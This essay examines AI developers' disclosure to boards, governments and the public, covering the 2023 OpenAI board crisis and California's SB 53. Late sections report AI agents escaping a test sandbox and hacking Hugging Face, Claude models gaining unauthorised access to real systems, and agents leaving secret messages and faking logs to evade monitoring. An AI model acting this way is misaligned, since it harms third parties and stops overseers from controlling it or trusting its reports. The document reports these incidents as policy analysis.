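# Telling leaders and the public about AI development: what disclosure should contain and how it affects trust

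## What disclosure, trust and staged briefing mean

In AI governance, disclosure means giving information about an AI system, or how it was made, to someone outside the team that built it. A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Boards of directors, regulators, legislatures, and ultimately voters and customers have the power to restrain these companies, but few of these people have any training in AI. They depend on the developers for most of what they know about the technology, and the developers have commercial and legal reasons to withhold some of it.

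### Who knows what

Even within an AI developer, people know different things about a model. The researchers who train it know what data went into it and how much computing power it took. Often a different group tests it and knows where it failed or misbehaved. Executives mostly work from summaries, and the board sees what the executives bring to it. A director may ask for anything, but she has to know what to ask for, and the answer comes from the managers she oversees.

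People outside the company see even less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists training data, safety problems during development and internal test results among the information that developers often do not publish. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outsiders cannot check a developer's account by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

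Users complain about a product on sale, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, gets none of this outside attention. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast this with nuclear power and drug development. US nuclear inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. By contrast, information about AI used inside a company gets out only when the company chooses to share it. Regulators need this information to oversee a developer, but can't get it without already having oversight.

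Developers do not fully understand their models either. Pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. An honest disclosure will therefore include estimates and say what developers don't know, both of which are harder to convey to a layperson than a test score.

### Three audiences

A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, hold back a release or order more safety work. Directors have a duty to keep the company's information confidential, so in principle they can see everything, including trade secrets, and management has little excuse for keeping a material fact from them.

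Government can legislate, investigate, buy and prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, mentions cyber defences, police work, schools and retraining as things officials could ready before a powerful model arrives. Some parts of government can keep secrets better than others. Intelligence agencies handle classified material every day, while a legislature has hundreds of members whose job includes debating in public.

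Citizens vote, buy, sue and take their own precautions, but the public can't keep information confidential, so whatever reaches them also reaches competitors, criminals and foreign governments. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example. For a capable adversary, a general idea can be enough, or just the knowledge that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb. Bostrom also warns that drawing attention to a weakness can be dangerous even when it is already public, because attackers often don't know where to look.

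In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers give the public high-level summaries and give regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail through secure channels. They think this would deal with most of the security and commercial risks of disclosure, but concede that it cannot protect a developer from a regulator who dislikes what it discloses.

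### What developers disclose, and in what form

Disclosure covers a system's capabilities and its development history. Capabilities are what the system can do. For example, the list by Charnock and colleagues includes whether a model in internal use marks a sudden increase in cyber-offence capability over the models on sale. Development history is the record of how the system was developed: data, computing power, earlier versions, test results, incidents, internal use and release decisions. An example is the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviewed.

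A minister deciding whether to warn the banks will first want to know what the model can do. The history of its development lets someone test the developer's claim about that. Belfield notes that the length of a training run, its computing power, the size of its dataset and the capability the developer expects should roughly fit together, because researchers have found regular relationships between such inputs and a model's performance. If they do not fit, there is reason to ask the developer why.

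This information usually comes in a few forms, some of which the law in California, New York and the European Union now requires. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards are public, but developers sometimes publish them late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article arguing for more openness, reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. A risk report is more ambitious, because the developer argues how much danger its models pose and why, so the reader has to judge the reasoning as well as the results.

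An incident notice tells outsiders that something went wrong. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into some systems at Hugging Face, which develops open-source AI models and tools. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that 23 members of the US House of Representatives then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had yet to release the relevant logs. The members knew that the incidents had happened, but without the logs they could not establish how, or whether the company had been negligent.

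AI companies also brief officials privately. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models and what these meant for cybersecurity, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's coming models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Unlike a document, a briefing lets the audience ask questions on the spot, but it usually leaves no public record.

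### Trust and trustworthiness

Advocates of disclosure often promise that it will build trust. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers who describe their internal use of models can establish more trust than those who say nothing, partly because disclosure creates a record against which others can check later claims. That record is the more important part of the argument, for reasons the philosopher Onora O'Neill has explained.

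Trust is a belief about a person or institution, while trustworthiness is a quality they have or lack whatever others believe. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a note from a meeting with business leaders, break trustworthiness down into honesty, competence, and reliability in both. The financier Bernie Madoff was widely trusted while he defrauded his clients of billions of dollars, and more trust in him would not have helped anyone. O'Neill thinks the sensible aim is well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. The statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018), in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, applied this to algorithms, arguing that organisations should not be trying to increase trust.

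In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that deception undermines trust but secrecy need not. Patients, for example, trust doctors who keep confidences. Publishing more reduces secrecy, but it doesn't necessarily reduce deception and can encourage it, because people who know their words will be published may shade the truth. It can also give readers more material than they are able to sort. People place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source, question that source and check whether the answers hold up.

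O'Neill also observed that trust seemed to decline in the same years that transparency increased. This is the weakest part of her case, because in the same lectures she doubted that opinion polls show much about trust, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants are still cross when their operations are late. By 2017 she thought the polls had changed little. The argument about checking holds whether or not trust declined.

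Information helps an audience to place trust only if that audience can access, understand and assess it. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, applied the same test to research data and added that others must be able to reuse the data. According to *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a post by a member of the group behind that work, releasing data in bulk does not usually meet the standard, and preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding. The most demanding condition is that the data be assessable, which the Royal Society (2014) explained as being able to judge both the reliability of the data and the competence of the people who produced them. Whether information passes the test also depends on the reader, which is why Boulton (2013) insisted that openness "must be audience sensitive". A minister can download a system card as easily as an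 engineer can, but she may not understand it, and she cannot assess it while the evidence behind it stays inside the company.

O'Neill proposes that those who must account for themselves do so to people with the time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it. Laypeople still have to trust these judges, but the problem is smaller because judges with access can find things that readers of a public document can't. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

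Making experts explain themselves to everyone has a downside. O'Neill worries that they will invent reasons fit for public consumption. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen adds a worse possibility, that they will start to act only on reasons outsiders can follow. He gives the example of a website that ranked charities by the share of donations that reached the people in need. The figure looked fair to casual donors, but it pushed charities to underfund the staff and systems that made them effective. A developer whom legislators judged by two or three published scores would face the same pressure. Nguyen still values transparency where the stakes are high and corruption is likely, and frontier AI meets at least the first condition.

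### Candour and alarm

Candour means telling an audience what it needs to know to make its decision, including what is unfavourable or uncertain. Alarm is fear or hasty action out of proportion to the evidence. Developers who withhold information often say they want to avoid causing alarm, which is a reasonable concern.

The case for candour is that others need time to prepare. Transformer argues that if a company learns its model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately, because they must build the defences. Silence can also cause the panic it was meant to prevent. Belfield warns that governments which first hear of a powerful model from a company's blog post will react hastily and may restrict the wrong things.

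But early evidence is usually poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, and those who wait may leave society exposed. Presentation can make matters worse because, as Bostrom observes, a vivid account can provoke reactions that the same facts in dry prose would not. In April 2026 members of Congress watched a demonstration of how AI models stripped of their safeguards could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing, and Representative August Pfluger afterwards called it "very scary". At a House roundtable that month, described in AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), another member asked the panel whether humanity might be engineering its own destruction through the AI race.

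Pfluger expressed fear, but he went on to make measured requests for guardrails and for work with industry. In September, after further warnings from people inside the industry, House Speaker Mike Johnson cautioned Congress against panic and an emergency session. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that no AI bill in the House looked close to becoming law before members left to campaign. On that evidence, frightening disclosures had caused considerable anxiety but very little hasty legislation.

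### Staged briefing

In a staged briefing, a developer informs different audiences in a planned order, giving each the detail it can act on and keep safe. The aim is to be candid without causing harm. Sixteen companies agreed to the outline of this approach in 2024 in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement made at a summit in Seoul. They promised to be transparent with the public, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield suggests, for instance, that a company could tell the public whether its security is sufficient and tell the government which specific measures it uses.

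One standard objection to staged briefing is that it creates insiders. Advance knowledge of a software flaw or a coming model is worth money and influence, and the people who hear last must live with decisions that others made without them. Access also becomes a political prize. In September 2026, for example, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI testing for all senators.

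The other objection is that staging lets the developer control the story. It picks the order, the emphasis and the date, and its first listeners may accept its version before anyone else can dispute it. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained to Transformer that AI companies do the homework and also grade it. A private briefing from the company alone adds no independent assessment.

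Both objections are serious, but they apply more to bad staging than to staging itself. Under O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception, a developer that withholds the details of an attack from the public while officials repair the weakness is keeping a secret, but one that assures the public a model is safe and tells officials the opposite is deceiving people. Secrecy is less easily turned into deception if an outside expert sees the evidence at the first stage and there is a fixed date for telling the public.

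Five questions therefore apply to any disclosure. Whom did the developer tell, and whom did it leave out? What did it tell them about the system's capabilities and history? How long had the developer known before it told them, and could they still act? Who could check the account, and with what evidence? What happened afterward? The last question needs care where trust is concerned because, outside a handful of experiments, the record mostly shows how people behaved. O'Neill points out that when people cannot opt out, their conduct is poor evidence of whether they trust. A government that keeps using a company's models after an unpleasant surprise may have no alternative.

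## OpenAI's board and the launch of ChatGPT, 2022–2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after four directors concluded that they could no longer believe what he told them. Five days later he was reinstated, and most of those directors were leaving the board. The evidence came out slowly. One of the directors described her reasons on a podcast in 2024, and a court unsealed thousands of pages of documents in January 2026. That spring, most of the people involved testified in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders.

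### What the board was for

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to build advanced AI safely and for the benefit of humanity, and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. By 2023 OpenAI was a big business that a nonprofit board still controlled, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, told the court that the board's mandate was to oversee the for-profit company.

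The directors' main power was that they could fire Altman, who ran the company, but they depended largely on him for the information they needed to decide when to do so. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities. Piedmont Exedra also reported that McCauley had believed OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that in her view it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

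Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. These three were familiar with AI, but they knew OpenAI only from outside. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. When the former directors say that "the board" did not know something, they generally mean these three and others who had left by late 2023.

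### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in the podcast interview that the board learned about the release on Twitter (reported in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath in testimony that the jury saw in May 2026. The lack of notice had not surprised her, because she was used to the board not knowing much, but it made her think Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company.

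Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without telling the board. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, this was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. McCauley agreed in her deposition that the failure to inform the board was one of the incidents behind Altman's dismissal.

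This is the best supported of the complaints, since three directors agreed on it under oath. It is also among the mildest, because none of them said that Altman lied about the launch. The directors also knew more about the technology than the Twitter story suggests. Toner testified that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4, then unreleased, to the board in the summer of 2022. The directors had therefore seen what the company's best system could do, but they had not heard that OpenAI had decided to release a chatbot to the public.

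### The safety reviews

The other disputes concern OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal committee that reviewed new models before release and was separate from the board of directors. Press reports have treated some of these disputes as one. For instance, Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* described a single incident in which Altman wrongly claimed that lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, from review before a launch in India.

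McCauley's deposition shows that these were separate events. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath quotes the passage where a lawyer read out six incidents and McCauley confirmed that each had contributed to the dismissal. Three involved safety review. Altman failed to disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without it, said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and claimed that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need review.

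There is little evidence about the test in India. McCauley answered the lawyer's question with "Yes", and the published passage gives no further detail. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Schizer, he referred to complaints that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had tested a version of GPT-4 without going through the review. If that was the Indian test, it may have been Microsoft that skipped the review, and the complaint against Altman would be that he did not tell the directors about it.

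The allegation about the enhancements is more serious, because the directors say Altman told them something false. According to Mint, Toner and McCauley testified that he misled them by saying a model had passed its safety review when it had not. This appears to be the same incident. The committee's records should show whether the review took place, but the published testimony does not include them.

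Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the safety board's review.

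Peters does not name the model, but in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his October 2025 testimony, OpenAI's lawyer calls the disagreement over Kwon's advice "the Turbo matter". Identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo also undermines part of Musk's case. Molo contended at trial that Altman had released it without a safety review, whereas Murati swore that she had it reviewed.

Murati's testimony allows for an innocent explanation. She described a "misalignment" between what the two men said, and Altman could have misunderstood his lawyer or heard what he wanted to hear. He also made the statement to Murati, not to the board, and the directors saw it later in screenshots. If Murati is right, the incident shows how Altman dealt with a colleague who asked about a safety procedure. The directors drew their own conclusions about how he dealt with them.

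### Altman's answer

Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to The Mendocino Voice (2026) account of his cross-examination, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The account includes no specific answer from him about ChatGPT's launch or the test in India.

Altman was more specific about OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in young companies. Toner said he had not told the board that he owned the fund, although he was serving as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Lopatto reported from the courtroom that Altman testified he had held the position temporarily for tax reasons and never received any money from the fund. His testimony answers the suspicion that he profited, but not the complaint that the directors had to find out for themselves.

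Nearly all the witnesses against Altman had some stake in the matter. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision to fire him. Murati and Sutskever had left to start rival AI companies, though Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Their testimony may still be true, and people with such different interests told similar stories. But their accounts were not fully independent, because the directors learned much of what they knew about Altman's dealings with his executives from Murati.

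### Why the board's explanation failed

Toner said there was no single cause. Whenever the directors raised a concern, Altman had an innocuous explanation, and each was plausible enough that for years they did nothing. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever approached Toner with his own worries. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He used a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

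On 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document dismissing Altman. A post on OpenAI's website announced the dismissal the next day, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever testified that they chose the words carefully. Altman said that the directors gave him the same phrase and refused to discuss their reasons. He warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

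Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, got no details either, though Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. He testified that the board looked to him like "amateur city". He offered to hire Altman and the whole staff. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept and complaining that the board's conduct had jeopardised their work. Murati's name was first, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

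The board accused Altman of withholding information from it, then told everyone else little about its reasons. Its statement gave no examples, so employees could not check the accusation. They could not ask whether a review had taken place or whether a director had really learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, because the directors had mentioned neither. Rumours spread instead, including one that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board, which Toner later denied. A second statement that Sunday accused Altman of a "lack of transparency" but again gave no example.

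The directors may have had little they could safely publish. Sutskever had got most or all of the memo's screenshots from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, so if the board had published the Turbo story, Kwon might have contradicted it the same afternoon. Sutskever also did not recall the directors discussing interviews with the people named in the memo. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

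Murati, the best-placed witness, did not speak up for the directors. Toner testified that Murati had no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the decision, and that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet that weekend she texted Altman that the directors had walked her through all their reasons.

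That text message is a reason to doubt that a better statement would have saved the board. Murati had heard the reasons and agreed with many of the criticisms, but she still worked to bring Altman back because she thought the company was about to fall apart. Sutskever changed sides for the same reason. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, signed the staff letter because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Employees also held equity worth billions of dollars. The letter is therefore good evidence that the staff wanted OpenAI to survive, but it is a poor guide to how many of them thought Altman was honest, which nobody measured.

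### The law firm's review and the verdict

Altman returned on condition that the old board leave. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and the directors had acted too quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

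Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that its concerns were not about product safety (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). This seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony, since half of the incidents she confirmed concerned safety reviews. The two accounts can both be true if the directors worried less about whether those models were dangerous than about whether Altman was telling the truth about those reviews.

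The summary did not say whether he had been. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Zilis testified that she was most concerned that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Without the report, outsiders had to trust the new board's account of the findings. The staff had earlier been asked to trust the old board's charge in the same way.

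The trial did not settle whether Altman had been candid with his board either. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission, and his lawyers used the former directors' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said during the trial that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jurors made no finding on Altman's candor, but the trial produced sworn testimony that anyone can now compare with his replies.

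### What a board needs to be told

The obvious lesson of ChatGPT is that the board should get advance notice of releases, which OpenAI could easily have given in confidence. With a week's warning, the directors could have asked which reviews the product had passed and what the company would do if it spread quickly. They might well have approved it anyway. Zilis complained about the company's silence, and Toner about what it implied. A rule covering only product launches would be too narrow. If Microsoft did run the test in India, the directors also needed notice of limited trials and of what partners were doing with OpenAI's models.

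A board also needs to hear the status of each required review from the reviewers. Sutskever was both a director and the chief scientist. In 2023 he thought he knew whether Altman had opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, but he later realised that he had not known. Two years on, he still could not say whether the model had been reviewed. A short written record from the safety board of what it had passed, what it had not yet seen and who had granted any exemption would have resolved both his uncertainty and the dispute about the three enhancements.

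Such a record has limits, because a model can pass an inadequate review. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Directors without technical training would need someone to explain how much a pass showed about a model's safety. OpenAI's board considered adding one of several AI safety experts in 2023, but Toner testified that it deadlocked, partly because Altman stalled and proposed candidates from commercial startups.

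Dissent from staff reached the outside directors late. Murati had set out her complaints about Altman's management in a September 2022 document, which she apparently gave to him. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. If the outside directors had heard from them in 2022, they could have tried something milder than dismissal, such as written reporting rules or a warning. By late 2023, Sutskever was telling them that they should fire Altman.

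OpenAI's exit agreements also discouraged departing employees from criticising the company by threatening them with the loss of their vested equity. One safety researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up his shares to avoid being bound. When this became public in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. If he did not know, a board that relied on him for information could not have learned about the provision even if he had been candid.

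That is the best argument for a source of information besides the chief executive. The outside directors had other sources, but mostly by luck. They found out about the startup fund because guests at a dinner happened to ask D'Angelo how it worked. They got Murati's screenshots because Sutskever had decided that Altman should go. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" to Altman. An informant with his own goal may still be telling the truth, but the directors needed a way to check what he gave them.

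Kwon could probably have cleared up much of the Turbo question in one conversation. The directors had good reason to hesitate, since they were secretly discussing whether to fire the chief executive and any call to his senior staff might have revealed the discussion. If they had met the general counsel and the safety reviewers privately several times a year, one more meeting would not have alerted anyone. They could have checked the memo's claims and heard Altman's response to the strongest ones before they voted. If they had still decided to dismiss him, they would have had facts to give the staff and Microsoft.

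## What California, New York and the European Union require developers to report

A company's directors can demand an answer from the chief executive, but officials and the public get only what a developer volunteers or the law requires it to disclose. Economists have a well-known argument that disclosure laws should be unnecessary, because companies with good news will publish it and people will infer that the silent ones have bad news.

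### Why voluntary disclosure stalls

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. A simple example has five developers, A to E, whose models carry risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on an agreed scale. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it. Customers and officials know only the range, so if no developer discloses its score, they assume each one's risk is the average, 30.

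That is unfair to A, so A publishes its score of 10. The four silent developers now average 35, which is worse than B's score of 20, so B publishes too. The average of the remaining three rises to 40, so C publishes, and then to 45, so D publishes. E stays silent, but everyone can work out that its score is 50. Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, people take silence to mean the worst score, and no law was needed to make developers disclose.

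The argument works only if claims can be checked. If E can claim a 10 and nobody can check, people have no reason to believe A's honest 10, and A gains nothing by publishing it. Frontier AI is often close to this case because outsiders cannot retrain a model and seldom see the logs.

Publishing must also do a developer little harm. Suppose it gives competitors information worth 12 points on the same scale. A gains 20 points by no longer being assumed to score the average of 30, so it publishes. B then gains 15 and publishes too. C would gain only 10, so it stays silent, and the process stops there. Outsiders then can't tell C, a middling developer, from E.

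Finally, the audience has to draw the right conclusion from silence. If customers keep assuming that any silent company would score 30, D and E do better by saying nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found in a laboratory experiment that people with poor scores tended to withhold them, and that the people judging them assumed the withheld scores were better than they were. A legislator who has never read a system card is even less likely to notice that one is missing. A developer may also be silent because it never ran the test, rather than because it is hiding a bad result.

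The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how far unravelling has gone in practice. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators about things like where a company got its training data and how people use the model. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) put the average at 40.

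Some of that fall may be because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The spread between companies is more informative, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney scoring 14 each. The leading frontier developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little reward for a high one. Developer C reasoned in much the same way. The industry as a whole is opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how that use affects society. The index counts only what a company discloses, so a high score does not show that the disclosures are true or that the model is safe.

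### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a law, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He then turned to a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They noted that tobacco companies had hidden evidence of the dangers of smoking from the public, and recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener's office summed up their approach as "trust, but verify" in a State Senate press release.

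Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

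A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages these risks, including the risk that a model in internal use will get around its overseers. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. Much of that report is basic information, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information also meets the requirement.

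The act lets each company set its own standards. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Because breaking a published promise is itself a violation, a developer with a vague framework can comply more easily than one that makes precise promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know. The office and the attorney general may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature,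 the governor or the federal government, but the clause permitting this does not mention the summaries.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if someone dies or is hurt as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The report can be short, with only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether internal use was involved.

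SB 53 treats secrecy and deception differently, much as O'Neill does. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it makes the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of them.

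### The first year in California

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that California's Office of Emergency Services had listed contact details but had not yet released its official reporting system. It also pointed out that the act does not define "discover", even though discovery starts the 15-day reporting period.

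The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework, which called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The group could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk level, but OpenAI had also written the safeguard rule and was the first to interpret it.

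The attack on Hugging Face that summer was a much harder case for SB 53. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to test how well its models could hack, and the models apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

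Nobody had died or been injured, so most of the definition clearly did not apply. It is less clear whether the clause on deception did. The law's text excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking, although KQED reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that agents cheating on a test did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke before the report appeared. In September his office told Mission Local that the act is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

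The outside investigation provided only some of the missing information. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity from 26 June, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. They could therefore report a good deal about what the agents did but little about when managers found out. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced his own investigation.

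It is hard to tell how well developers obeyed the rest of the act because the incident reports and quarterly summaries are confidential, and the state's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027. Even Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Legislature predicted in the act that more information would benefit public trust, but the public has so far had little to base that trust on because most of the filings are secret. The act also does not assign anyone to measure public trust.

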